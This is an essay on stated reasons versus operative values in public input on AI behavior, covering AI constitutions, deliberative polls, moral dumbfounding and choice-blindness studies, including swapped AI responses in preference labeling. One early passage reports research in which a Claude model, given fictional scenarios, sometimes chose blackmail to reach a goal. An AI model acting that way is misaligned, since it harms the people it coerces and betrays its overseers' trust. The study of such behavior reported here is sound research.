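# Stated Reasons and Operative Values in Public Input on AI Behavior

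## Judgments and reasons in public input on AI

Developers and researchers gather public input on AI behavior by asking members of the public, and not only engineers and company staff, how an AI system should act. They use surveys, organized discussions and websites where people propose rules and vote on them. Participants give judgments (for example, that one answer is better than another, or that the AI should never do a certain thing) and often reasons for them. A reason can be sincere and sensible and still have little to do with how the person reached the judgment. This does little harm in conversation, but it does more when a developer turns the reason into a rule, because the model will then apply the rule to cases the person never saw.

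### Why developers ask, and where the answers go

People ask chatbots for things on which reasonable people disagree, such as a crude joke, a verdict on a political dispute, or a blunt critique of a conspiracy theory. More capable models do not resolve these disagreements. In mathematics a smarter model needs fewer instructions because there is a right answer to find, but OpenAI, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), argues that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make between values. At present, mostly company employees make these choices, as McMullan and Frazier (2026) point out in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, with some outside consultation but without popular consent comparable to that behind a legal constitution.

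*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that developers should not alone decide how AI behaves. It draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argued that the task is to find principles that people widely hold to be fair, rather than to identify the one true moral theory and program it in. If the procedure for choosing principles gives nobody an arbitrary advantage, people may accept a result they would not have picked. Legitimacy is also a stated aim of the survey OpenAI describes in *Collective alignment* (2025).

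The answers can end up in a constitution, a written list of principles that a developer uses to train or evaluate an AI model, though some constitutions are much more than lists. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude itself uses the document to generate conversations in which a principle might matter, responses that fit the principles, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can then train later versions of Claude on this material, so one sentence in the constitution may lead to a large number of training examples, many of which no human author had in mind. OpenAI trains its models to follow a similar document, the Model Spec, and uses a suite of test scenarios to check whether they do. It writes the Model Spec mainly for human readers, who can use it to tell whether odd behavior is a bug or intended.

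Anthropic's earlier constitution was a set of standalone principles. The 2026 version explains the reasons behind them, in the hope that a model that learns the reasons will cope better with situations nobody foresaw. There is some evidence for this in *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a Claude model in fictional scenarios that offered it an unethical way to reach a goal, such as blackmail. Further training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant passed up the opportunity cut the rate of bad behavior only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values. The reasons in those transcripts were good, but if training on reasons affects a model's behavior this much, a mistaken reason could plausibly carry over to new situations too.

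### What participants hand over

Organizers use three main formats, and these differ a good deal in what the participants have actually handed over by the end.

In a deliberative poll, as the political scientists Fishkin and Luskin describe it, organizers give a random sample of people a questionnaire before and after they deliberate. In between, participants read balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and question competing experts and politicians. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports on one such poll about AI agents (systems that plan and act on a user's behalf), which brought together 503 people from the United States and India in November 2025. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives one of the guiding questions as "How should AI agents be used?", and the answers were about as broad, such as a wish to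 give final approval before an agent acts. Participants surely gave many reasons in the small groups, but a questionnaire mostly records their conclusions.

A citizens' assembly also relies on random selection, and it ends in a text. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends on how their local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. That assembly dealt with a county's use of the technology and left the conduct of the models themselves alone. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, has called for one on frontier AI, independent of both the labs and national governments. Assemblies often attach a written rationale to each recommendation. Such a rationale belongs to the group, and individual members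 may have voted for the recommendation on quite different grounds. (Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies are both mini-publics: groups of citizens, usually picked by lot, who learn about an issue and discuss it.)

Huang and colleagues crowdsourced a constitution by letting participants vote on general statements and add their own, then building the document from statements with broad support. Participants saw statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and chose agree, disagree or pass. They did not see a concrete AI response or have to explain their votes.

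Surveys can also work from the other end, with concrete cases. In OpenAI's survey people ranked four responses to a prompt, explained their choices, and scored and wrote criteria, a criterion being a written statement of what a good response to that prompt should do or avoid. (A set of criteria is a rubric.)

Developers also consult people in less formal ways. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes Anthropic's dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. These dialogues may inform Anthropic's constitution, but the groups were invited and are not a sample of the public.

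Votes on general statements are a poor guide to how people would judge particular cases. Two people can agree that an AI should be as helpful as possible and still disagree about how it should handle a hard request. Rankings have the opposite problem, because any finite set of them fits many different rules. Suppose someone ranks a long, cautious answer to a medical question below a short, direct one. They may have disliked the length, the caution, or a phrase that sounded condescending, and each of these suggests a different rule for the next medical question. A written reason seems to solve this problem by picking out one rule. That is a good argument for asking people to explain their judgments, provided their explanations are accurate.

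### Four terms

A *stated reason* is the justification a person gives for a judgment or choice. An *operative value* is a consideration that drives the judgment, meaning that the judgment would change if only that consideration changed. An *endorsed value* is a consideration the person thinks ought to drive their judgment, whether or not it does. A *rationalization* is a stated reason that did not help produce the judgment and that the person made up afterward to justify it.

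The reason a participant states is often also the operative one, and one the participant endorses. For example, a participant who ranks an answer last because it gives the wrong dose of a medicine will usually give that as the reason, would rank the answer higher if someone corrected the dose, and thinks doses ought to matter.

A stated reason is a rationalization if the consideration it cites played no part in the judgment, even if the person sincerely believes it did. Reasons written down after the judgment are not necessarily rationalizations. Most surveys ask for the judgment first, and an explanation given later can still be true.

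The definition of an operative value can give the wrong result for a single judgment when either of two considerations would be enough to produce it. For example, a reader might object to a joke that is both false and cruel, and would reject it on either ground alone. Removing only the falsehood or only the cruelty would not change the judgment, so neither consideration would appear operative, which is clearly wrong. Looking at more cases, including jokes that are false but kind or true but cruel, resolves the problem, since a single judgment is rarely enough to establish what drove it.

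### Three causes of a gap

When a stated reason differs from the operative value, the person may not know what drove their judgment. They find a plausible explanation and report it in good faith. Asking again will probably get the same answer, so it is probably better to compare their judgments on cases that differ only in the consideration suspected of driving those judgments. Psychologists use the term *self-insight* for how accurately a person reports what drives their judgments.

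Some people know their reason but do not state it. It may be embarrassing or tedious to type out, or they may expect a more respectable reason to count for more. Public input gives them a motive to withhold it, since they know that somebody will act on the answers. Huang and colleagues, for example, told their participants that the process would result in rules for training a chatbot. More privacy might help these people answer candidly, but it would not help people who are mistaken about their own reasons.

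Some people have no settled view before they are asked. They give a *constructed preference*, which forms as they answer and so depends on how the organizers put the question. The case for deliberative polls rests partly on this worry. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, holds that conventional polls capture "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines", because most people have little reason to spend time on the trade-offs. Constructed preferences seem likely in input on AI behavior, since few people have a long-held opinion on questions such as how much an AI agent should infer from a user's location. Time and information can help people reach a steadier view, but that view is partly new, and it would be a mistake to report it as what they had thought all along.

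On a survey form, all of these appear as a judgment with a sentence underneath. They can also occur together. Someone can have a vague dislike they only half recognize, prefer not to look into it, and settle on an explanation as they type.

### A joke about a politician

In an invented case, a survey participant who supports one of two large parties reads an AI's joke about a senator from her own party. In the joke, the senator never got round to reading a bill he wrote, so he votes against it. She rejects the joke and writes that it "could misinform". Later in the survey, she sees the same joke about a senator from the other party and does not object. Across the survey, she objects to every joke that targets someone from her own party and to no others, regardless of how likely a reader is to take the joke for fact.

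A developer who had only her comment to go on might write this rule:

> Rule A: Do not write jokes about politicians that readers could mistake for fact.

A developer who worked from the pattern in her judgments would arrive at something else:

> Rule B: Do not write jokes about politicians from this participant's party.

The two rules give the same result for the joke she rejected, so that joke cannot help anyone choose between them. They give different results for the same joke about her own senator under a large heading that reads "Satire". Rule A permits it, because the label removes the danger that anyone will believe it, but Rule B does not.

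| Joke | Rule A | Rule B | The participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her party, no label | Refuse | Refuse | Objects |
| Her party, clearly labeled satire | Write | Refuse | Objects |
| Other party, no label | Refuse | Write | Accepts |
| Other party, clearly labeled satire | Write | Write | Accepts |

Rule A goes against her judgment in two of the four cases. A developer who puts it into a constitution because of her comment has encoded a rationalization, since the model will follow the reason she gave for her judgment, which is not what produced it. The developer could also cite her comment as evidence of public support. The rule is the same whether she is fooling herself or was too embarrassed to write "he's on my side".

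The second row of the table matters most for the diagnosis. If she had dropped her objection when she saw the label, the risk of misinforming people would have been part of her actual reason for objecting. Her fault would then be a double standard rather than rationalization, because she would be applying a real standard to jokes about her own party and waiving it for jokes about the other side.

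Rule B matches her judgment in every row, but it is a terrible rule. Her operative value is partisan bias, and a model that followed it would shield one party from ridicule, violating the objectivity that OpenAI lists among its defaults. Adding more participants would not obviously help, since supporters of the other party may have the opposite bias, and a tally of operative values would then protect whichever party had more supporters in the survey. She might well reject Rule B if she saw it written down. Her endorsed value could easily be that jokes about both parties should meet the same standard, which differs from both her stated reason and her actual judgments.

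So discovering what moved her does not settle what the AI should do. Rule A could still be the better rule, and a developer might reasonably adopt it for the sake of the many people who worry about false claims that pass for jokes. But her rejection of the joke is not evidence for Rule A.

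## Moral judgments that do not rest on the reasons given

The participant who objects only to jokes about her own party is hypothetical, but psychologists have been looking for real people like her since at least the 1970s. Their experiments bear on three easily confused claims: that people sometimes have no reason to offer for a judgment, that they sometimes offer the wrong one, and that their judgments sometimes follow a principle they cannot put into words. The most famous experiment concerns the first claim, which has the weakest evidence.

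### Explaining a choice by guessing

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices and evaluations. On their account, someone who explains a choice relies on a theory about what would lead a person to choose that way, usually one she has never spelled out, rather than on a memory of how she chose. She reports only the possible causes that seem plausible to her. Her report can still be true, but only because her theory happens to fit the case.

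In their best-known experiment, shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They picked the rightmost pair about four times as often as the leftmost, and explained the choice by some quality of the fabric. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the experimenters asked about it directly.

This is good evidence that people give wrong reasons, since the fabric could not have made the difference. Its implications for self-knowledge in general are less clear. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reexamination of the stockings experiment, argues that skeptical readings of it are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper may well know that the last pair struck her as the finest without knowing why. But somebody who wants to turn her choice into a rule needs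 to know why it did.

Nisbett and Wilson also drew on older experiments, including one in which Philip Zimbardo and colleagues persuaded people to repeat a learning task while receiving painful electric shocks. Some were told that the research was very important, and others were told only that the experimenter was curious. Those given the weaker justification learned faster the second time and had weaker physical reactions to the shocks, as if they had decided the shocks were not so bad. Yet they did not describe them as significantly less painful.

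Another experiment, by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, is more worrying for anyone who runs a survey. They had people write essays against their own opinions, which tends to change the writer's view when the writer feels free to refuse. The writers' views did change, but when the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, the writers reported their new opinions as their old ones. Similarly, a participant whose view of AI changes halfway through a questionnaire could sincerely say she had always held her new view.

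Part of the case rests on missing data. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that in experiments like Zimbardo's, what people said about their feelings was unrelated to how they behaved, so they asked the investigators for the correlations. Only three still had the data and could supply them, and all the correlations were close to zero. The published papers did not report these correlations, and Nisbett and Wilson took this as a sign that the others were no stronger. Their suspicion is reasonable, but three correlations are a small sample.

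They did not hold that people are always wrong. They predicted accurate reports when the real cause is easy to notice and sounds like the kind of thing that would matter. A wrong dose in a medical answer meets both conditions. The order of the answers on the screen meets neither. If a survey has a position effect like the one with the stockings, participants will presumably explain their rankings by what the answers say. Shuffling the order would keep the bias out of the totals without making any one person's explanation true. (Choice-blindness experiments, in which people defend an option they never picked, press the same point harder, while other research finds self-reports a good deal more accurate than the stockings suggest.)

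### Haidt's social intuitionist model

In *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed a similar idea for morality, proposing that moral judgment comes before moral reasoning. Most earlier models were rationalist, meaning that they treated judgment as the product of reasoning.

In his model, a person who encounters a situation has an intuition, a sense that the act is good or bad, without being aware of having weighed anything. Her judgment follows from that intuition. She usually starts reasoning afterward, often because somebody has asked her to justify herself, and she looks for support for the judgment she has already made.

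The model is "social" because people also influence one another's judgments. When a person gives her reasons to others, any reasons that persuade them do so mainly by triggering new intuitions. Her verdict alone can have the same effect, since people are sensitive to what their friends and allies think. Haidt also allowed for two kinds of private change of mind, both of which he thought were uncommon. A person can reason her way to a conclusion that overrides a weak intuition, or she can imagine the situation from someone else's side and so trigger a competing intuition.

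If Haidt is right, most of the comments people write under their rankings come from a search for reasons after they have already made a judgment. That alone does not make the comments rationalizations. *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015) separates the question of which facts influence a moral judgment from the question of whether intuition or deliberation produces it, and points out that answering one does not settle the other. So a judgment's being intuitive is a weak argument against the reason given for it. A better test is to remove the reason and see whether the person still makes the same judgment.

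### The dispute over Julie and Mark

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) used a story about two adult siblings, Julie and Mark, who have sex once while on vacation. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret, decide not to do it again, and feel closer afterward. An interviewer asked students whether this was OK and argued with those who said no. The interviewer could answer objections about birth defects by pointing to the contraception, and objections about emotional damage by replying that there was none. Only 20% of the students approved at the start, and 32% by the end. Many of the others ran out of arguments and said they could not explain it but just knew it was wrong. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons".

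This appears to support the claim that people can maintain a moral judgment when they have no reason available for it. The study had about 30 participants, all students at one American university. It appeared as a departmental report at Lund University but never in a peer-reviewed journal. For almost two decades, it was the only direct evidence for an effect that psychologists and philosophers often discussed.

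But the students may not have believed the story. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) had 24 undergraduates rate how believable its details were, from 0 to 100. These undergraduates found it easy to believe that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but did not believe that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20).

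Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved. The interviewer told 19 of these that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none changed their minds. At the end, all 21 said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences, although 15 had at some point given what looks like a dumbfounded answer, choosing the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of the 21, all 17 agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressure to drop them or had thought they were supposed to answer as if nobody would be harmed.

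The students dropped some reasons that the interviewer had not answered. Several had objected that the act *could* have hurt the siblings, and a happy outcome does not refute that, just as getting home safely does not excuse drunk driving. Ten had said that incest is wrong in itself, and seven of them declared themselves dumbfounded after hearing that no harm was done.

In their last study, Royzman and colleagues counted people as dumbfounded only if they condemned the siblings with no reason left to do so, meaning they believed that the siblings came to no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only when it harms someone. Of 53 students, 14 held both beliefs, and only four of the 14 had condemned the siblings. In follow-up interviews, one of the four withdrew the condemnation, one gave up the principle about harm, and one explained that he had only meant to report what society thinks,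 so only one of the 53 students counted as dumbfounded.

This is a strong criticism of the original interview, but it shows less about what caused the students' judgments than it may seem to. Royzman and colleagues allow that some students may have condemned the act first and then inferred from its wrongness that it must end badly. A student like that is not dumbfounded, because she sincerely believes in the harm and so has a reason to disapprove, but her reason may still be a rationalization.

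### The reply about false exclusions

McHugh, McGann and colleagues argued in *Reasons or Rationalisations* that people's agreement with a reason does not show that it influenced their judgment. In their example, John suggests a swim, and Pat says that changing and drying off is too much effort. John agrees, and adds that a surfing competition will have made the beach crowded anyway. Pat endorses this reason ("Yeah exactly!"), but he had already decided not to swim before John mentioned it.

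They ran the Julie and Mark story online with three samples. After reading counterarguments, participants could say that there was nothing wrong, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they could not think of a reason. The researchers counted the last answer as dumbfounding. They first applied the rule from Royzman's final study, which removes anyone who endorses a reason based on harm or on norms. Then they applied a narrower rule, which removes those people only if they had also mentioned that reason in their own words when first asked to explain their judgment.

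| Participants | Dumbfounded before any exclusions | Dumbfounded under Royzman's rule | Dumbfounded under the narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 20 | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 |
| 111 | 21 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 61 |
| 502 | 88 | 9 of 84 | 52 of 294 |

McHugh and colleagues' main evidence against Royzman's rule comes from the people who said the siblings did nothing wrong. In each sample, between 53% and 56% of them had also endorsed a reason that was supposed to explain why people condemn the siblings. McHugh and colleagues call these cases false exclusions because, under the rule, these people count as having a reason for a judgment they did not make.

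Putting these people back adds no cases, because they would never have counted as dumbfounded. They matter because they show how readily people agree with a principle that does not govern their verdict. Some of them may still have been consistent, since they may have expected the siblings to get hurt but thought that was the siblings' own business. The narrower rule has the opposite weakness, because a person can have a reason and not bother to type it.

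McHugh and colleagues also tested whether people apply a harm principle consistently, by asking about risky activities in general, boxing, and contact sports such as rugby. One of the 111 participants did. The test seems too demanding, since someone can coherently think that incest damages families and have no objection to rugby. The researchers accept that people might hold more specific principles about harm.

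Their point about Royzman's interviews is stronger. Four of the 53 students looked dumbfounded until an interviewer pointed out the inconsistency in their answers, and pointing it out is also a form of social pressure. Besides making people drop reasons they hold, an interview can pressure them into making their answers consistent when they had no reasons for their judgments.

So dumbfounding probably does happen, but to a minority of people. In the first two samples, 62% and 49% of participants said they had a valid reason, while fewer than 20% admitted to having none.

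McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, looked for the effect outside the West, with four stories per person. The share who gave a dumbfounded answer at least once was 50% of 42 students in China, 49% of 181 Indians, and 39% of 253 people mostly from the Middle East and North Africa. Each person had up to four chances to give such an answer, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier, much lower ones. For the incest story alone, the rates were 17% in China and 18% in India, close to the earlier rates. The researchers replaced that story for the third group to avoid giving offense. All the samples came from universities or their graduates, so they do not represent the countries involved.

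Dumbfounding also occurred outside taboos, which is the most useful result for other subjects. The highest rates in India (26%) and in the Middle Eastern and North African sample (19%) came from a story about pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five people. People do discuss whether it is right to sacrifice one life for several, and there are respectable arguments on both sides.

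People who cannot explain a judgment may still have reasons for it. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, draw on long fieldwork in Madagascar, where people expect incest to bring failed crops, capsized canoes and dead children on the whole community. When asked why, they are stumped, and offer many partial answers that do not satisfy even themselves. Astuti and Bloch think these people see incest as a threat to kinship, and therefore to the possibility of having any social rules, which is hard to explain to an interviewer. They suggest that the American students may have been confused for a similar reason. Fieldwork of this kind cannot measure how often that happens, but the suggestion is plausible. If it is right, "it's just wrong" is sometimes short for a reason that is hard to put into words.

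### Principles people follow but cannot state

All of this work starts from a judgment and tests whether the person has a reason for it. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) took what seems a better approach in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*. They first established which considerations affect people's judgments, then checked whether people could name them.

They tested three principles. The action principle is that causing harm is worse than allowing it. The intention principle is that harm someone uses as a means to a goal is worse than harm they merely foresee as a side effect. The contact principle is that harming a person through physical contact is worse than doing so without touching them. To isolate each one, the researchers wrote pairs of stories that differed in a single respect. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into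 the path of a runaway boxcar, so that his body slows it and saves five people. Changing one feature at a time gives three comparisons:

| Principle | What changes from Evan's case | Explanations that accounted for the judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, and does not | 81% |
| Contact | Frank pushes the man off with his own hands | 60% |
| Intention | Dennis diverts the boxcar to a side track, and his lever also happens to drop a man there | 32% |

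The researchers used 18 pairs with varied content, and the percentages cover all the pairs for each principle. The 332 people in the main analysis rated each act from forbidden to obligatory, and in all but one pair the average ratings differed significantly in the direction the principle predicts. Participants then saw up to five pairs side by side, with a reminder of which act they had judged more permissible, and explained the difference. The researchers accepted any explanation that fit the person's ratings, even if it did not name the principle they had in mind. The percentages are shares of the 526 explanations they analyzed, and one person could supply several.

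The result for the intention principle is the best evidence in this literature that people follow a principle they cannot state. In 22% of the explanations for the intention pairs, people said they were unsure how to justify their ratings, and in 17% they denied any moral difference between two acts they had just rated differently. Others claimed to have clicked the wrong button, or assumed facts that the story ruled out. Some probably had clicked the wrong button, since the average differences for most of the intention pairs were small. But plain mistakes should be equally common whichever principle a pair tests, and people gave such excuses after 9% of their judgments of intention pairs but only 5% of their judgments of action pairs.

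The contact principle produced a different problem, because people could often see that touching the victim had affected their judgment but were reluctant to say that it should.

The results for the action principle support the use of stated reasons. Four in five explanations were adequate, so at least for this principle, a developer who read people's comments would learn something true about their judgments. Participants may have worked out the principle only when they saw the two stories side by side, rather than using it to make their judgments, but a process that collects reasons only needs those reasons to be accurate.

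These patterns may not even be moral principles. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between acting and omitting, and between means and side effects, also affect people's nonmoral representations of events. They give evidence that the pattern in moral judgments comes from these representations. If so, a developer who finds that the public's judgments follow the intention principle has learned how people perceive actions, and should be slow to call that principle a value the public holds.

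### Deterrence and desert

People can clearly state a principle for punishment and then not follow it when they choose sentences. In *Why Do We Punish?* (2002), Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson had people recommend sentences for crimes described in short stories. They varied features relevant to what offenders deserve, such as the seriousness of the wrong, and features relevant to deterrence, such as the likelihood of detection. A crime that usually goes undetected needs a harsher sentence to have the same deterrent effect. Participants expressed strong support for deterrence, but the sentences they chose followed what offenders deserved and changed little with the likelihood of detection.

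If these participants had cited deterrence to justify a particular sentence, they would have been giving the wrong reason, though deterrence may still be the value they endorse. A less damaging explanation is that they had not worked out what deterrence implies, and would have changed their sentences once someone pointed out its connection with detection.

The same mismatch could easily arise with AI. Suppose a participant says a chatbot should refuse to explain how to pick a lock because refusing will prevent burglaries. If she wants to prevent burglaries, her answer should depend on whether the same instructions are easy to find online. If it depends instead on how shady the person asking seems, she is judging what he deserves.

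### From taboos to ordinary questions about AI

None of these experiments concerned AI, and the Julie and Mark interview is a particularly poor model for a public-input survey. Björklund and colleagues wrote the story to remove the usual reasons, and their interviewer rebutted any that participants still gave. Ordinary questions about chatbots leave people plenty of reasons to give, since an answer can be false, dangerous, preachy, or too long. Survey participants also seldom have to defend their reasons, so they will rarely have nothing to write. The greater danger is that, as in the stockings experiment, they will give a plausible reason because it is readily available, whether or not it produced their judgment.

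McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, attribute dumbfounding to a lack of practice at giving reasons, since people learn that taboo acts are wrong without ever discussing why. A few rules for AI are probably like this. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot should not use racial slurs, and few people have ever had to defend that view. If asked whether a chatbot may use them for a novelist who wants realistic dialogue for a bigoted character, they might have a firm verdict but few reasons for it. By contrast, most people have no habitual verdict on how much money an AI agent may spend without asking, so they are more likely to construct a preference on the spot.

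Royzman and colleagues' findings about disbelief apply more directly to public input on AI. Suppose survey participants must assume that a chatbot's medical advice is correct, then say whether it may leave out the suggestion to see a doctor. A participant who answers no and writes only that "it just shouldn't" may not believe the assumption and may think she isn't allowed to say so. In that case she has a good reason, that chatbots make mistakes, but leaves it out because of how the question is worded.

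The paired cases of Cushman and colleagues probably apply best to AI behavior, because the cases in each pair differ in the structure of the action, and AI agents will perform actions with the same structures. An agent might mislead a supplier to get a customer a refund. Or it might get the refund with an honest message that it knows the supplier will misread. If people judge these as they judged Evan and Dennis, many will object more to the first and be unable to say why. A developer who had only their comments would not see the distinction and could easily write a rule that treats the two cases alike.

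## Reasons given for choices people did not make

In the stockings experiment, the effect of position showed up only in the totals, so nobody could tell whether it had influenced a particular shopper. Choice blindness experiments can test individuals. A person chooses between two options, and the experimenter secretly swaps her choice for the option she turned down and asks why she picked it. If she does not object and gives a reason that fits only the option she rejected, that reason cannot have produced her choice. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented the method as a way to revive the research that Nisbett and Wilson had started.

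### Swapped faces

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants objected immediately to only 13% of the swaps. Including those who later claimed to have noticed something raised the figure to at most 26%.

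Some people cited a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blond woman. Others described the face they had chosen, praising a smile while looking at someone solemn. Independent raters compared the explanations of swapped and unswapped choices and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. The two sets were also similar in length, but they averaged only 38 and 33 characters, which left little room for a difference to appear.

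### Reversed moral opinions

Few people expect to have good reasons for whom they find attractive. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the same thing with moral opinions. They approached people in a park, and 160 rated their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, such as whether it can be permissible to do something that might harm the innocent. The rest rated current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

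Some of the survey's statements were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When a participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a stronger patch of glue and came off, uncovering the same statements with their meaning reversed. The ratings stayed in place, so a participant who had strongly agreed that the state should not be allowed to monitor e-mail now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should. The experimenter asked her to read out and explain three of her ratings, two of which were now beside reversed statements. After each reading, the experimenter summed up the position ("so you do agree that...") to rule out a misunderstanding.

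Participants caught 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed controversies as they read them. The figures rise to 44% and 50% if they include participants who said afterward that something had seemed wrong. Overall, 69% of participants missed at least one of their two reversals. Those who caught one usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

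Weak opinions only partly explain why people missed the reversals. The missed reversals moved ratings by an average of 4.4 points, from more than two points on one side of the middle of the scale to the same distance on the other. People caught more reversals of their more extreme ratings, but they still missed 31% when they had chosen a 1 or a 9. Participants who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing the reversals than the others.

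Participants also argued for the reversed positions. Three raters read the transcripts without knowing the original ratings and judged which side each explanation supported. They agreed unanimously that 53% of the participants had argued at least once for the opposite of what they had originally said. Participants whose reversed ratings were more extreme also tended to argue more forcefully. A developer with only the transcripts would have counted some of them as firm supporters of views they had just rejected.

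Some people may have been citing considerations that did affect their judgment but were outweighed, rather than inventing arguments. A person who opposes state surveillance usually knows the case for it, and the threat of terrorism may be why she rated her opposition a 7 and not a 9.

Hall and colleagues point out that their results only partly fit Haidt's model. Haidt would expect people to find reasons after the fact. But if a gut feeling had produced the original rating, the reversed statement should have felt wrong, and often it apparently did not.

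### Whether reversed political attitudes last

Participants in the park learned of the trick right away, so nobody could tell whether the reversed opinions would have lasted. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with the same limitation, run during a Swedish election campaign. The researchers altered people's answers on the issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, so that each person's overall score favored the opposite coalition. Participants detected at most 22% of the alterations, and 92% of participants accepted the score. As many as 48% were then willing to consider switching coalitions.

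The effect on votes did not appear in Argentina. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar test before the 2015 presidential election. None of the 56 people tested in person changed their voting intention, although they missed 60% of the alterations to their answers. Online, participants accepted 55% of 4,848 altered answers, but only 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a control group whose answers were not altered. That difference could easily be chance. Some in-person participants said the questions did not touch on their real political beliefs. It seems that people can accept a false record of their views on a dozen issues without changing their vote, which may depend on something else.

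*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants. People marked their agreement with 12 political statements on a tablet, and the software moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only confirmed the answers on the screen, and the other half also explained them. People corrected about half of the alterations. All participants rated the statements again a few minutes later and about a week later. The table gives the share of answers that were on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original in these later ratings, with the first experiment before the second.

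| Original answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73%, 67% | 41%, 47% |
| Altered, and the participant corrected it | 10%, 6% | 10%, 8% |
| Not altered | 11%, 13% | 12%, 17% |

The first row may overstate the effect, because people mostly accepted alterations to answers they had been less sure of, and those answers might have drifted anyway. However, initial confidence did not predict how far an opinion moved. A safer comparison includes all altered answers, whether or not people corrected them, and it shows a modest but lasting effect. The alterations moved opinions by 12 or 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes, and after a week the shift was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

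Explaining an altered answer seemed to strengthen the effect. When people accepted an alteration, their opinions moved about 10 points further if they had argued for the new position than if they had only confirmed it. Making the argument may have persuaded them. But the people who had to explain their answers also corrected somewhat more of the alterations, so the altered answers they accepted may not be comparable with those the other group accepted. Across all altered answers, the difference between the groups was small and not statistically significant.

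People can also misremember what they originally said. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017), participants who had accepted an altered answer later misreported their original one in the direction of the alteration 68% of the time. They misreported 19% of their unaltered answers.

Swaps appear to change preferences between faces only temporarily. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found that swaps changed how attractive people rated the faces on the same day, but not about two weeks later. The most useful result for surveys is that, when choices were not swapped, people preferred the chosen face by a wider margin on the first day if they had explained the choice than if they had only made it. Seeing the chosen face again may account for some of this, but asking for reasons could strengthen a real preference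 as well as a false one.

### Swapped AI responses

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to a task that developers use to train models. Wu had 50 people on an online platform each compare 20 pairs of AI responses and pick the better response in each pair. After ten of the comparisons, they had to justify their choice on a new page, which showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." On four of those ten pages, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

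Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected by Wu's count. Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected. One of them had picked an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then swapped in a muddled answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

Wu also sorted the justifications by which response they described:

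| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| A reason that fit the swapped response | 42 | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| A reason that fit the original choice | 69 | Praise for details about Columbus that only the original had |
| Something too vague to tell | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

This breakdown reflects better on the participants than the headline figure does. They clearly justified the response they had not chosen in only 21% of the swaps. When they did not object but wrote something specific enough to match to one response, it fit their original choice more often than the swapped one. Many apparently still had their own reasons in mind and wrote them under the wrong response.

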